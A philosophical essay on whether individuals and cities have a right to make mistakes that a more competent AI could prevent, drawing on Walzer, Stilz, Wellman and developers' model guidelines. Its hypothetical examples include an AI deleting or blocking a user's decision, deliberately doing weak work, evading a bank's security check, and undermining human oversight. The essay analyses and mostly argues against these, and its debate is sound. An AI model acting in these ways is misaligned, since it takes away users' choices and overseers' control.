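Means and ends are often hard to separate, because most goals are vague until someone acts on them. A widower who asks an AI to plan his retirement seems to be asking only for means, until the AI has to choose between a flat near his grandchildren and a house by the sea. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, notes that people partly discover their values by making decisions. If the AI chooses for him, the widower may never find out that he would have wanted the flat. A sensible AI would bring that choice back to him and handle decisions about bond yields itself.

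The patient can let the AI decide how to pursue her goal, or let it choose the goal as well. If she tells the AI that she wants the best chance of seeing her daughter's children grow up, and it books the operation, it is serving a goal she chose. If she says only that it knows best what matters, she has left the choice of goal to the AI too.

### Ulysses at the mast

A person who can take back a delegated decision keeps her right to err, because she can take it back for a bad reason. A patient who let the AI book her surgery can still refuse at the door of the operating theatre. Binding delegation is different, and the standard example is Ulysses. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begs to be freed. When he hears the song, he signals for release, and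 they tie him tighter.

Hardly anyone thinks Odysseus's crew wronged him by refusing to untie him. He had told them to ignore that demand, and the Sirens' song had taken away his ability to weigh listening against drowning. The crew did what he had wanted when he could still understand the decision.

In English law, the Mental Capacity Act similarly lets an adult withdraw an advance refusal of treatment, or revoke a lasting power of attorney she has given someone else, while she has the capacity to do so. The advance refusal takes effect only if she later lacks the capacity to decide about the treatment herself.

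Cases where a person never regains the capacity to decide are harder than Ulysses's. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy, and imagined that she had signed a document while well refusing treatment for any other serious illness. Dworkin thought doctors should respect it because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this sacrifices a woman who enjoys her days to values she no longer holds. Perhaps neither her earlier wishes nor her later ones should clearly prevail. But the case is hard because the later Margo can't make the decision herself, whereas most people who change their minds about an AI are still able to decide.

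Suppose a man of 40 gives an AI control of his savings until he is 60 and tells it to ignore any request to change this. At 47 he wants the money for a sailing boat. He is sober, and he has read and believes the AI's forecast that he will sell the boat at a loss within three years. By his own standard he is making a mistake. Still, he understands the decision as well as he did at 40, so the crew's reason for ignoring Ulysses does not apply to him. If being wrong were enough to discount his present will, the AI could ignore every revocation it disagreed with.

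Parfit imagined a case in which a person's values change. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and to lose his ideals as he ages. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks for it. In middle age, he asks her to consent. If he is still the same person, the man who received her promise is now releasing her from it. If he has changed so much that he counts as someone else, it is unclear what gave the young man authority over him. Many people will still side with the young man, but probably because they are thinking of the peasants.

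People often bind their later selves with mortgages and marriages, but those commitments give somebody else a claim. The AI that manages the man's savings has no such claim because, unlike a bank, it hasn't lent him money that it is entitled to get back.

A rule that a capable person can always take a decision back at once would be too strict. A smoker who has asked an AI to lock up his cigarettes will want one at eleven at night, and because he is still capable, the rule would make the AI unlock them. He could instead agree beforehand that the lock opens 24 hours after he asks. The AI would then follow any wish that lasts a day, without having to judge which of his wishes is really his. This works because a day without cigarettes is only a small hardship. With a notice period of thirteen years, someone who wanted to sail would lose much of the life in which he might have done it.

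### From informing to overriding

An AI that expects someone to choose badly can do many things short of taking over the decision. After a terrible shift, a nurse tells her AI assistant to send a resignation letter, and the assistant correctly predicts that she will regret it.

The AI can tell her that she will lose a bonus due in three weeks, or warn her that she is probably making a mistake, without interfering with a right to err. If she didn't know about the bonus, telling her lets her decide with accurate information about her job. Warnings could become interference if they turned into threats or if the AI chose its words to exploit her exhaustion, and repeating a warning forty times would at least be harassment.

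The assistant could schedule the letter for eight in the morning by default, unless the nurse asks to send it now. She keeps the decision if the assistant tells her about the default and she can change it with one tap, but if it doesn't tell her, it has made part of the decision itself. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who advocates nudges, argues that they are inevitable because people always choose within some framework. Koralus replies that many old cities have a layout that nobody planned, and that many changes in framing make little difference to what people choose. So the need for some default is not enough to justify one designed to steer the nurse.

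Delay is harder to classify. Pausing long enough to check that she means it is like stopping the man at Mill's bridge to ask whether he knows it is unsafe. Once she has confirmed, holding the letter until morning blocks her choice for a night. If a new employer needs proof by midnight that she has resigned, the delay defeats her choice altogether.

If the assistant declines to send the letter, it only withholds help, since she can still send the letter herself. Her claim against interference does not entitle her to help. She may have a separate claim to the assistant's help because she pays for it, as a patient may have a claim on her doctor, but that claim comes from the contract and not from her right to err.

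Refusing to help can be a form of interference. If the restaurateur's bank refuses to return her savings, it interferes, because the money is hers, whereas refusing her a loan only withholds help. The same applies if she has given an AI her passwords, files or authority to sign. She may need its cooperation to take them back, and by refusing it would keep control of her affairs. A refusal also comes closer to blocking someone as the alternatives disappear. If every email service used assistants that refused to deliver rash resignations, the nurse could complain that she had no way to resign by email, even though each service had only declined to help.

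The last step, which a right to err forbids, is to override her, for example by deleting the letter after she has sent it or writing to the hospital in her name to withdraw it.

Calling an AI's output advice can be misleading. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. Doctors are formally free to prescribe more than it advises, but those who do get labelled as overprescribers and risk losing their licences, so few can safely ignore it.

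### What developers require

Companies that build AI have begun to write down which of these steps their models should take. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It tells Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". For example, if a user wants a software bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Claude should also care about the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. On this approach, Claude would tell the nurse that she may regret her letter and then send it.

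The constitution describes users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". If this means that users know best, it will become less true as AI improves. It holds up better if it means that users are capable enough for the decision to be theirs.

Other people get a different kind of protection. Askell and colleagues distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should only take into account, such as third parties. Being ethical, which includes avoiding inappropriately dangerous or harmful acts, generally takes priority over being helpful. A stranger's interests can therefore outweigh a request that would endanger them.

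Even then, Claude should decline openly. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage in which Claude is asked to act as a "transparent conscientious objector". It may keep its reasons to itself, but it must not deliberately do poor work and imply that this is its best. A user who knows that Claude has refused can look for help elsewhere, but a deliberately weak letter would defeat her plan without her knowing it.

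Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that it is right, because imperfect training may have given a model bad values or mistaken views. This is a good reason now, but it rests on doubt about the AI's reliability, so it gives humans no permanent right to overrule an AI that is known to decide better. Askell and colleagues accordingly tie the priority on oversight to the current period of AI development.

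OpenAI revised its guidelines, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

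The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that bears most directly on a right to err. A user might regret sending an angry email, so the model can raise considerations the user has overlooked and help them reflect. But it should not act as though the user has already changed their mind just because it predicts they will. This applies however accurate the prediction is. If the nurse resigns on Tuesday, the assistant should treat that as her current decision, even if it is certain she will want her job back by Thursday.

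The Spec also requires models to respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier described the conflict with users' wishes more explicitly. It told models to follow instructions except in certain categories that call for refusal or a safer response, and its examples of harmful instructions included requests for self-harm instructions and for help with violence. Refusing in both cases is consistent with a right to err, because it only withholds help. It is less clear how the new Spec handles closer cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have answers that several reasons would each settle on their own, so they teach little about difficult cases.

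Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the widower's AI can complete a transfer only by evading a bank's security check, it should return to him with the transfer undone. This protects the bank from his errors, and it also protects him from an AI that goes beyond what he delegated.

These documents are partly aspirations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), reported that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. The companies can also rewrite the documents. But Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that the duty to respect users' autonomy falls on the people who design and use AI systems, since the systems have no duties. If they are right, a developer that deleted its rules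 on user autonomy would still have a duty to respect it.

### When taking it back gets harder

The right to take a decision back from an AI is less useful to someone who has lost the ability to make it. Buijsman and colleagues think that autonomy within a field such as medicine or finance requires both skill and values that are authentically one's own, and that AI support can erode both.

Studies link reliance on AI and other support systems to weaker skills. Financial professionals who relied more on AI reported knowing less about their customers' finances and about how to work without it. Auditors who had mostly worked with support systems were less able to do audit tasks than others with similar experience. Students who had reviewed one another's work with prompts from an AI gave shorter and more generic feedback once they lost the prompts.

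Losing a skill often doesn't matter if the AI decides better anyway. Buijsman and colleagues accept that calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic and that this is rarely a problem. They say much the same of a programmer who can no longer code alone but produces better code with an AI. Lost skill becomes a problem when someone wants to stop using the AI. After twenty years, the widower can still legally dismiss the AI that runs his money, but he may have no idea what to do next. He still has the capacity to decide, since someone could explain his options to him in plain words, but the obvious candidate to explain them is the AI he wants to dismiss.

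Changes in values are more worrying. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues discuss, people used a writing assistant biased towards one answer to write posts about whether social media is good for society. Their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to reflect the assistant's bias. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 percent when it didn't.

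Greater competence does not remove this problem. If working with an AI gradually changes the standard by which a person judges it, its record can improve even though its choices are no better by the person's original standard. The widower might start out wanting to leave money to his grandchildren and end up caring mainly about returns, which the AI is very good at producing. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change of values is authentically someone's own only if they could become aware of it. They add that changed values are harder to repair than lost skills, partly because the person then has to choose between two inconsistent sets of values.

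Their main remedy is to give people work of their own instead of having them correct an AI. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI read the scans independently, and any patient whom either one flagged had further tests. This detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising the whole task. By contrast, management consultants who let an AI write the first draft of a report did 23 percent worse at problem-solving in a 2023 study. Today's AI would presumably write better drafts, but the consultants would get no more practice.

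Buijsman and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI, and "positive friction", meaning small obstacles that prompt people to reflect on what they value. They acknowledge that there is still little evidence for friction. A widower who practises by making one investment a year himself will probably choose a worse one than the AI would, but he may find that worthwhile to remain able to take over.

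### Asking questions instead of steering

Koralus wants to change what an AI does when someone asks it for help. He starts from a dilemma. Without AI, people may face so many complicated decisions that they lose agency, the ability to act effectively. If AI guides their choices, they may lose autonomy, which he calls "autocomplete for life", because the priorities behind those choices no longer come from them.

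Koralus's model for avoiding both is a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure a student knows the main views and questions in an area, and helps the student reach a view that can withstand those questions. The tutor doesn't try to win the student over, and the two may end up disagreeing. He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever of the relevant questions came up.

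He illustrates this with a food delivery app. A customer in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after long reflection. One evening a large banner shows what is popular in the area, and the customer, afraid of missing out, orders that instead. The banner removed nothing from the menu, but it led the customer to a choice they would have reversed if asked a few questions about it.

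An AI built on this model might ask the patient whether she would still refuse surgery if she could recover at home, or what she would want her daughter to understand. It would not put surgery at the top of her screen in green. If she still refused after thinking about these questions, the decision would still be hers, and she would have tested it more thoroughly.

An AI can also steer a person by asking questions. Koralus accepts that a manipulator can look like a philosopher, and that a tutor's opinions affect which questions come up. He therefore requires the AI itself to seek the truth and to aim at the person's equilibrium. But more than one answer may be stable. The restaurateur might be able to live with either adventure or security, and an AI that predicted her well could lead her to endorse either one by choosing what to ask first.

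Koralus also wants users to control their own systems, choose among competing ones, and draw their questions from communities they wish to join. This makes it less likely that one company or government pushes everyone in the same direction, and he thinks societies learn better when many people work things out separately. These measures do less to limit the influence of one AI in one conversation, but the AI could at least tell the restaurateur when it thinks her decision could reasonably go either way, and then stop asking questions.

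### Relying on others

Someone might reply that relying on others is ordinary and often wise. A woman who lets an accountant do her taxes, her sister choose her glasses and a pilot fly her to Lisbon is no less the author of her life than someone who does everything himself, and she has more time for what she cares about. Buijsman and colleagues agree that depending on technology for one task often leaves people freer to pursue larger goals. A reasonable person also doesn't examine every choice. Koralus remarks that people enjoying dinner with friends need not ask whether there are lovelier friends at another table. If it makes sense to rely on an accountant who is somewhat better with money, it makes even more sense to rely on an AI that is far better.

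This is right about most delegation. But the accountant, the sister and the pilot each handle one small part of the woman's life, and none of them could take over the rest. A single AI could handle all of it, so she might make a hundred sensible delegations and find that she no longer decides anything important. She can also ask a second accountant about the first, but she would naturally ask her AI whether to rely on it less.

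These are reasons for her to keep some decisions and to review those she delegates from time to time, but they do not justify anyone else in stopping her from delegating. Handing over too much may be a mistake, but a right to err covers that mistake too. A government would need a better justification for banning her from using the AI than knowing that she would be happier without it.

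## A community's claim to govern itself, even badly

Unlike the patient and the restaurateur, who decide mostly for themselves, the residents who voted down the AI's budget decided for everyone in their city, so their claim to err needs its own defence. In *Philosophy and Democracy* (1981), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer asked what authority philosophers would have in a democracy if they discovered the truth about justice. He thought they could offer the people their conclusions but had no right to impose them.

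According to Walzer, the people have a claim to rule because they are the ones who must obey the laws, however much or little they know. Laws can bind them as free men and women only if they also make the laws. Walzer took this argument from Rousseau and worked out its consequences without defending it. One is that the people have a right to act wrongly, much as they have a right to act stupidly.

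Walzer limited a people's right to govern itself, even badly, to "some area". A people may redistribute its own income but not a neighbouring nation's. Its laws must be general, so it may help the sick but may not give a particular group special treatment. It also cannot give up its right to decide in future, or take that right from some of its members. Walzer resisted adding the condition that the people must choose what is right, because somebody else would then have to check their choices and could step in when they chose wrongly.

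He imagined two buttons on his desk, one to enact policy A and one to enact policy B. Even if he was sure that A was right, he thought that as a citizen of a democracy he would have to wait for the people's decision, and press B if they chose B. If A is right, he has a good reason to argue for it in the assembly, but that may not be a reason for him to enact it. An AI that handled a city's payments would face the same choice, because it could spend the money according to its own budget or the one the residents passed. Knowing which budget was better would not give it the authority to decide between them.

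A resident who supported the AI's budget but lost the vote believes that the AI's budget ought to pass and also, as a democrat, that the majority's budget ought to pass. The philosopher Richard Wollheim thought these beliefs were contradictory. González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, answers that the first is about which policy is just and the second is about which procedure should settle the matter.

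She could escape the conflict by adopting the majority's view, but if everyone did this there would be no majority view to adopt. González-Ricoy compares this to friends ordering a shared dish who all vote for whatever they expect the others to want. Or she could obey only because she lacks the power to impose the better budget. The philosopher Richard Arneson accepts the implication that anyone with the power to enact the correct policy should use it.

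González-Ricoy gives three reasons to respect the vote, any of which would be enough: people reasonably disagree about justice, overriding them would be paternalistic, and they have a right to do wrong democratically. A very capable AI might end much reasonable disagreement. The case for respecting the vote would then depend on the other two reasons, and it is an open question whether a community has a right to do wrong.

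### Hell and heaven

Opponents of colonial rule claimed a right to err for whole nations. Gandhi wrote in *Young India* in March 1931 that freedom is worthless unless it includes "freedom to err and even to sin", and in October of that year that every nation is fit to manage its own affairs, "no matter how badly". Both remarks appear in *The Gospel Of Freedom*, a collection of his statements.

Manuel Quezon was president of the Philippines when it governed most of its own affairs under American sovereignty. At a student speaking contest in Manila (*Speech of President Quezon on Civil Liberties, December 9, 1939*), he repeated his best-known remark, that he would rather have "a government run like hell by Filipinos" than one "run like heaven by Americans". He quickly added that he was not admitting that Filipinos would govern like hell, much less that any foreigner could govern like heaven.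 Under the Americans, he said, a tenant farmer who left his landlord while in debt to him could go to jail, and Quezon himself had got rid of that law. A longer version of the remark, reproduced in quezon.ph's *That most famous phrase* (2025), includes a reason for his preference, that "no matter how bad, a Filipino government might be improved".

So Quezon's two practical arguments were that foreign rulers neglect the people they rule and that a people that governs itself can correct its mistakes. Gandhi made the second argument too, in December 1947, when he called making mistakes and correcting them the proper way for a nation to progress. Both arguments are strong against the empires Quezon and Gandhi faced, but weak against an AI that understands what tenant farmers need, provides it, and corrects its own errors faster than any legislature would.

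Without the practical arguments, Quezon's remark expresses only a preference for being governed badly by his own people over being governed well by others. Many people share that preference, but that doesn't establish a right. Anyone who thinks it reflects a right has to explain what is wrong with being governed well by others.

### Rule that people can recognise as theirs

The political theorist Anna Stilz argues in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) that a state has a right to rule a population and its territory if it meets three conditions. First, its people must rightfully occupy the territory. Second, the state must secure basic justice, which includes physical security, subsistence, core personal freedoms and the freedom to deliberate, and it must respect the same rights for outsiders. Third, it must represent its people's shared political will. Stilz summarised this view in *Territoriality,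 Sovereignty and Secession*, an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021).

A group has a shared political will, in Stilz's sense, when its members are jointly committed to a common political enterprise and to certain values, procedures and institutions for running it. They can disagree about almost any particular law, as long as they regard the institutions that coerce them as appropriate and as their own, rather than as a hostile or alien power. Stilz thinks people have an important interest in being able to see their institutions this way because laws shape their lives so deeply.

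In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, she illustrates the interest with her own university department. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she wants the department to make these decisions together. If the dean overruled the department and hired the candidate she had voted for, she would feel disrespected even though she got her way. The outvoted resident could say the same if a national government overruled her city and imposed the AI's budget, which she had supported.

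In 1945 the Allies occupied Germany after a just war. Stilz imagines that the United States had then annexed its zone after a referendum in which Germans and Americans had equal votes and the Americans won because there were more of them. Even if the United States had governed the zone very well, Stilz thinks the annexation would have been illegitimate. If governing well were enough to give a state the right to rule, a well-run state could legitimately annex its neighbours whenever it could do so without violating anyone's individual rights.

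The example also shows why Stilz does not equate self-determination with voting, since the Germans would have had votes but been outvoted. She told Morales-Gálvez that she disagrees on this point with the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks democratic control is enough to reconcile state coercion with freedom.

Legitimacy and justice are therefore different on Stilz's account. A legitimate state can have unjust laws, and someone who is right about justice may have no right to enforce it. Her standard of basic justice works for states much like the capacity threshold works for patients. A state that falls below it loses its protection against interference, but a state that meets it keeps that protection even if another government, or an AI, would rule more justly. The comparison is imperfect because the threshold for patients concerns what they are able to do, while the one for states concerns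 how they treat people.

### Wellman's objection

Wellman argues that Stilz cannot get a state's right to do wrong from an individual's. His reply can be set out in steps:

1. An individual's right to do wrong does not cover violations of other people's rights. (This is Galston's limit on Waldron's thesis.)
2. A state that commits an injustice violates somebody's rights.
3. So the individual's right to do wrong gives the state no right to commit injustices.
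4. The value of collective self-determination does not give it one either.
5. Even if it did, it would protect only injustices to the state's own members, and never injustices to outsiders.

One reason to accept the fourth step is that a state's injustice usually falls on particular members, not on the whole group. Suppose, similarly, that two parents and their three older children vote to keep the youngest child at home to do the housework while the older three go to school. Five people have wronged a sixth, so it would be misleading to say that the family has made a mistake about its own life. Belonging to the same family as the child gives the five no extra protection and, if anything, makes the wrong worse.

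The same point applies to a state with an established church. Suppose the state lets everyone worship as they please but taxes people of every faith and none to pay the clergy of one denomination, and most citizens cherish the arrangement. The state may well meet Stilz's conditions, and then, on her account, a neighbouring state would have no right to force it to give up its church, even if the arrangement is unjust. On Wellman's argument, it matters whether the tax violates the rights of an atheist who has to pay it. If it does, the believers are wronging her, and their commitment to one another is a poor reason to let them continue. If it doesn't, outsiders should probably keep out, but we can explain why without giving the state a right to commit injustices.

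Immigration tests the fifth step. According to Wellman, Stilz holds that a legitimate state acts unjustly if it turns away immigrants who would do no harm. If a nurse who has a job waiting and would burden nobody has a right to enter, a state that refuses her violates that right. She never joined its political enterprise, and it is hard to see why its members' commitment to that enterprise should give them a claim against her. In a book with Andrew Altman, Wellman (2009) maintained that a legitimate state may exclude all would-be immigrants. He can consistently say that the nurse must stay out, because he does not think that excluding her wrongs her.

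The same book defends a right to self-determination for legitimate states, and treats it as a right of the group that does not reduce to the rights of its members. Wellman requires states to protect their people's human rights adequately and to respect everyone else's, but within those limits they may govern themselves, even badly. So if the city's residents turn down better roads and shorter waits at the clinic without violating anyone's rights, Wellman has no evident reason to let an AI overrule them. His disagreement with Stilz is about injustice, and largely doesn't affect a city's right to make foolish choices.

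### Stilz's answer, and who may correct an injustice

In *Reply to My Critics* (2021), Stilz maintains that a state sometimes has a right against outside interference even when its decisions depart from social justice. She argues that people have a strong interest in governing themselves together, so outsiders should respect what they decide by a legitimate procedure. This answers part of Wellman's objection because it does not rely on comparing a state to a person who harms only himself. Although the believers are not entitled to the atheist's money, they have an interest in settling the question through institutions they share with her. She might share that interest if she would rather persuade her fellow citizens than have a foreign government rescue her.

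She might also prefer rescue. If she does, Stilz's answer amounts to saying that the other citizens' interest in their procedure outweighs her complaint, at least when the injustice is not too grave. Øverland and Barry, in *Do Democratic Societies Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2011), reject this position in its general form. They define it as the thesis that others have a duty not to intervene actively when a democratic society chooses certain wrongful policies by democratic procedures. They note that even its defenders may exclude the worst cases, such as a majority enslaving a minority, but argue that the thesis fails for lesser wrongs too.

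The thesis surely appeals to people partly because intervention has usually been harmful and self-interested. A foreign power that wanted to end the church tax would have had to send an army or wreck the country's trade, which would have hurt people much more than the tax did. It would also have had its own motives. These problems don't show that the society has a right to its injustice, and a capable AI could avoid most of them. If a neighbouring state's AI found a way to refund the church tax to everyone who objects to paying it, and changed nothing else, the believers would lose only money that they had no right to take. They seem to be in the same position as the man at the dinner party whose friend interrupts him before he can reveal the secret.

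That is a powerful case for Wellman's side, but it depends on the AI stopping at one tax. Nearly every budget treats somebody a little unfairly. A bus route serves one street better than another, or a tax break goes to homeowners who need it less than tenants do. If the AI were allowed to correct every such unfairness, it would decide most of the budget. Walzer saw the same danger in judges, because the more rights they enforce, the less the people have left to decide. If courts enforced a philosopher's right to welfare, he argued, they would soon be deciding what the welfare system should look like and, indirectly, how much tax people paid.

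So the authority of whoever corrects an injustice matters, as well as how serious the injustice is. If the citizens have set up a court to review their laws, the atheist can ask it to strike down the church tax, and the believers can hardly say the ruling was imposed from outside. But the citizens haven't authorised the neighbour's AI to review their laws. When a government starts to starve or enslave some of its members, the victims' need for help matters more than who authorised the helper, and Stilz's condition of basic justice allows for this. On her view, people who suffer lesser injustices must put up with them until they can change the law from within. That is a real burden, and it seldom falls on the people who voted for the injustice.

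Gandhi seems to have been drawn to both sides. In September 1931 he wrote that he wanted a constitution that would give India, "if need be, the right to sin". A few lines later he wrote that there could be no room in such an India for the curse of untouchability.

### The people who pay for a city's mistakes

Even a city's innocent mistakes harm people who did not make them. Suppose 55 percent of voters reject the AI's budget, which would have paid to repair a pothole, and the pothole then breaks the axle of a car whose owner voted for the budget. She is almost as much a third party to her neighbours' error as a cyclist is to the error of a driver who hits him.

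One vote gives the woman very little control over what the city decides. Stilz compares a diner who chooses her own meal with one whose friends decide by majority what she will eat. Only the first diner chooses for herself, and the second gains little from having one vote among many. The residents' individual rights therefore do not together give the city a right to err, because a neighbour's claim to run his own life does not extend to the woman's car.

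Stilz's account does better here because it depends on whether she shares a commitment to the city's way of deciding. If she does, losing the vote is like losing an argument about whom to hire. Otherwise the decision is alien to her, however many neighbours supported it. In 1939, a student in Quezon's audience feared that Filipinos would lose liberties after independence. Quezon called such views close to treason and suggested that anyone who preferred American rule should become an American citizen. Even with Filipinos running the government, that student would not necessarily have had a part in running it.

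In Stilz's view, people who reject the institutions because they hold gravely unjust political values have no claim to self-determination. Those who are too few or too scattered to run their own institutions have to compromise, because neighbours cannot each live under a separate law of property. But a persistently alienated group that lives together and could govern itself decently has a claim to do so. The same reasoning would support a poor district that loses every vote on clinics and wants its own council. An AI that moved money to the district might give it better clinics, but the district would be no more able to make its own decisions.

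Children are a harder case. They have no vote, have made no commitments, and may be harmed more than anyone else by a bad school budget. The voters' interest in governing themselves gives them no claim over someone else's education. But children must live under decisions that others make, whether those are voters or an AI. Stilz points out that pensioners have a stake in what her child will one day earn, since taxes pay their pensions, but this does not entitle them to a say in whether the child learns piano or programming. She adds that no family should have the right to leave a child uneducated.

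A city's authority over children presumably has a similar limit. Residents may choose a school budget somewhat worse than the AI's, but not one that leaves children unable to read. Within that limit, the AI's greater competence gives adults a strong reason to follow its advice, because it is the children who will attend the schools. But children also have an interest in being able to help govern the city when they grow up, and better schools cannot fully make up for losing that ability.

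People who live in the city fifty years from now can complain only about mistakes with lasting effects, such as selling the reservoir or borrowing so heavily that interest takes a third of their taxes. They will barely notice one bad year of road repairs. Walzer's rule that a people cannot give away its future right to decide suggests that the claim to err weakens as the error becomes harder to undo. The rule protects later voters' power to decide, and a debt that large would remove much of that power even if the constitution stayed the same.

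A community's claim to govern itself badly is most clearly limited when its decisions affect outsiders. González-Ricoy sets aside such decisions, which include declaring war and setting fishing quotas. Stilz gives the example of smoke from Peruvian factories drifting into Bolivia. If everyone affected could vote on the emissions, about 30 million Peruvians would outvote 10 million Bolivians if nearly all of them wanted to protect their industry. Stilz suggests that an international commission might balance the two countries' interests better, as long as it heard both sides and let them appeal. People can therefore have a claim that a decision take account of their interests without having a claim to help make it. An AI might do the commission's work very well, and Peru could not object that it had lost a right to pollute Bolivia.

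### Whether an AI could know what a city wants

A defender of the AI might say that all this treats it too much like a foreign governor. The American governors had their own ideas about what Filipinos needed, but the AI could find out what the residents want, in as much detail as they can give, and enact exactly that. On this view, it would carry out the city's will more faithfully than a vote, which reduces everything a person thinks about schools, clinics and roads to a yes or a no.

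*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) examines the methods such a system might use. Opinion polls assume that a small random sample thinks as the whole population does. Deliberative polls first bring a sample together to learn and argue, so they estimate what the public might think if it had the chance to do the same. On the online platform Pol.is, participants write statements and rate one another's, and an algorithm picks out statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. Newer systems use language models to question people about their views, summarize what a group thinks, and sometimes predict how each person would rate a summary.

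Each method assumes a different idea of what represents a group, so they can give different results for the same people. Suppose that 70 percent of residents want a new stadium and the rest hate the idea, while a little over half of each camp would like more buses. A poll would put the stadium first. An algorithm that looks for agreement between opposing camps would choose the buses. Both results are accurate, but neither is *the* will of the city. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the collective will is indeterminate. People can construct more or less reasonable representations of it, but it does not exist independently of some procedure.

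An eighteenth-century puzzle from the French mathematician Condorcet illustrates this. Suppose the city has a spare million, and three equal groups of residents rank the options for spending it as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Schools | Clinics | Roads |
| B | Clinics | Roads | Schools |
| C | Roads | Schools | Clinics |

Two thirds of the residents prefer schools to clinics, two thirds prefer clinics to roads, and two thirds prefer roads to schools. Whatever the AI funds, most people would rather it had funded something else. It can know every resident's ranking and still find no fact about which option the city prefers. Somebody has to choose an option or a procedure for choosing one, and predicting residents' preferences more accurately does not help with that. The restaurateur was in a similar position if she had no fixed view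 of how much adventure and security mattered to her before she chose between them.

However, the indeterminacy of the collective will cannot fully explain a right to err. In the city case, the AI's budget would give residents more schools, clinics and road repairs for the same taxes. If it gives them more of all three, groups A, B and C should all prefer it, and the puzzle disappears. Residents who vote it down are then making a plain mistake by standards they all share, unless they object to something other than what the budget buys. A right to err has to cover that mistake too.

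Walzer thought that people value their institutions partly because they made them, through a history of bargaining and struggle, much as someone might keep a familiar possession when offered a better one. He thought they also value the process itself. If the residents' budget took effect only when it matched the AI's, they would still hold meetings and vote, but the vote would not affect which budget was adopted.

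Revel and Pénigaud think the new tools can help people understand one another and find agreements they had overlooked. They want people to use a system's output as a compass and warn against treating it as a binding decision. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer called Multivac interviews one citizen, the "voter of the year", and then decides who will run the country. The citizens of such a country have lost the occasion on which they settle what they want, even though information about what they want is still available.

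### An AI that the residents can dismiss

Now suppose the city's residents get tired of their own budgets. They vote to let the AI set spending for the next four years, within taxes they approve, and they can end this at any time by another vote. This may be delegation rather than an override, and it is doubtful that Quezon's complaint applies to it.

On Stilz's account, the residents could remain fully self-determining. She argues that a people might agree, after free discussion, that its monarch is especially wise and good at interpreting its shared commitments, and leave daily decisions to that monarch. They would govern themselves as much as they would in a democracy, provided that the monarch's decisions carried out those commitments in reasonable ways and the people had some means of withdrawing their authorisation. These conditions do not require the ruler to be one of the people.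 Mark Carney, a Canadian, ran the Bank of England from 2013 to 2020, and people did not regard this as Canadian rule over Britain. American rule in the Philippines was alien because Filipinos had not chosen it and could not end it by their own decision.

On Walzer's account, it matters that the AI is not subject to the laws it would make. It pays no taxes and has no children at the city's schools, so it has no claim of its own to rule and holds only the authority that the residents lend it. That is a good reason to lend it for only a short time. If the residents handed over the budget for thirty years with no way out, people who were five at the time would live under the arrangement until they were 35. Unlike the man who tied up his savings until he was 60, they would never have agreed to it.

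A community can also have a legal right to dismiss an AI but find it hard to use. Walzer considered what would happen if a people wrote a philosopher's principles of justice into its constitution and left judges to apply them. The people could always amend the constitution again, but he suspected that this would become harder in practice as the legislature lost energy. A city that had closed its finance department and held no public argument about spending for ten years would be in the same position, because if it dismissed the AI, nobody would be able to draft a budget. Gandhi thought that golden shackles were "far worse than iron ones" because people who wear them tend to forget that they are there, and people in a city with excellent roads would have little to remind them that they depend on the AI.

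The residents could keep their power over the budget by using it. They might practise by drafting one part themselves each year. They might also set up a jury of residents to hear appeals against the AI's budget. In ancient Athens, a citizen could challenge a decision of the assembly before a jury chosen by lot. Walzer notes that the jury's verdict prevailed although nobody credited the jurors with special wisdom. The residents' jury could similarly have the city's authority to reject the AI's decisions, even if its members knew less than the AI about subjects such as drainage.

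Stilz takes seriously a different objection, that equal votes express citizens' equal status, so a people that gives up voting loses that expression even if it still governs itself in her sense. Rule by an AI might be less objectionable on this ground than rule by a king, because no resident would stand above the others, provided that no resident, company or official could privately direct the AI. The residents in this example also still vote on the taxes and on whether to keep the system, so they keep an equal say over the decisions on which everything else depends.

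The people who voted against adopting the AI are like anyone else who loses a vote. If they accept the city's way of deciding, its choice to delegate is not alien to them, though they can still campaign to reverse it. If a religious community in one district rejected all government by AI for years, Stilz's argument would favour letting the district set its own budget where feasible.

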